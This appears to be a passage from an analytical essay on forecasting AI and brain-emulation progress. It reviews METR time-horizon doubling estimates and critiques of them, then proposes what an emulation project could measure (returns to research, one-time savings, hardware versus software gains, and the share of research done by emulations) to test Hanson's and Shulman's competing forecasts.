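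The measured doubling time depends on the starting date. In January, METR (2026) calculated 197 days for the whole record but 131 days from 2023 onwards. METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person matter much less. When ErnestScribbler (2026) varied those estimates in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, although one kind of error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

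Even if the length of tasks AI can do doubles steadily, its ability may still not improve steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) adds that in real work at OpenAI and Google, AI handles far shorter tasks than extrapolations from test scores suggest, and that at OpenAI the length grew more slowly than those extrapolations predicted. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. An em's record could mislead similarly if the staff measured its cost on short tests of conversation while buyers wanted it to work for months.

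### What to measure in a new emulation

The most useful figure the managers of an em project could collect would be the gain per unit of research, which is much better evidence than a graph of cost by year. For every shortcut they tried, including those that failed, they could record the hours of human and em work it took and how much it saved. If each doubling of cumulative research brought fewer doublings of efficiency than the last, that would support Hanson's view that gains get harder to find. Steady returns would be evidence against it, at least over the range the project had covered.

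Forecasters should also separate out the savings that can happen only once. Suppose that skipping updates to idle synapses accounted for a factor of 5 in the 7.3-fold gain over two years. All the other work made the em only 1.46 times as efficient, and that is the better estimate for the next two years unless someone expects to make another large cut. If most of the savings were one-time cuts, that would suggest a slowdown. Continued improvement would be more likely if the savings came from many different changes and work on one often led to another.

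Known limits restrict how much further any trend can go. For the matrix program rewritten from Python, one such limit is the maximum speed of the chips. If a project were close to every known limit, that would support a forecast of a plateau, unless the project changed its approach. A project far from them would have room to improve, but that wouldn't show that anyone could find the improvements soon.

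The staff could test old and new em programs on old and new chips to measure what hardware contributes, as researchers did with SAT solvers. If the em became eight times cheaper to run and the old program became four times cheaper on the new chips, software contributed only a factor of two. Costs would probably keep falling at the pace of the chip industry even after the programmers ran out of ideas. The managers would also need to record how many chips they bought.

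The share of research done by ems determines how much of the feedback in Shulman's argument has begun. If extra ems are as useful as the first, doubling their efficiency on the same hardware adds about 10 per cent to the project's research when ems do 10 per cent of the work, and about 90 per cent when they do 90 per cent. With a low share, the early record would mainly show what people can achieve, and would support neither Hanson nor Shulman on what happens later. A high share would support Shulman's forecast if the returns to research stayed above the threshold for an explosion. If the returns were falling quickly towards a known floor, it would instead point to a short burst of improvement followed by a plateau.
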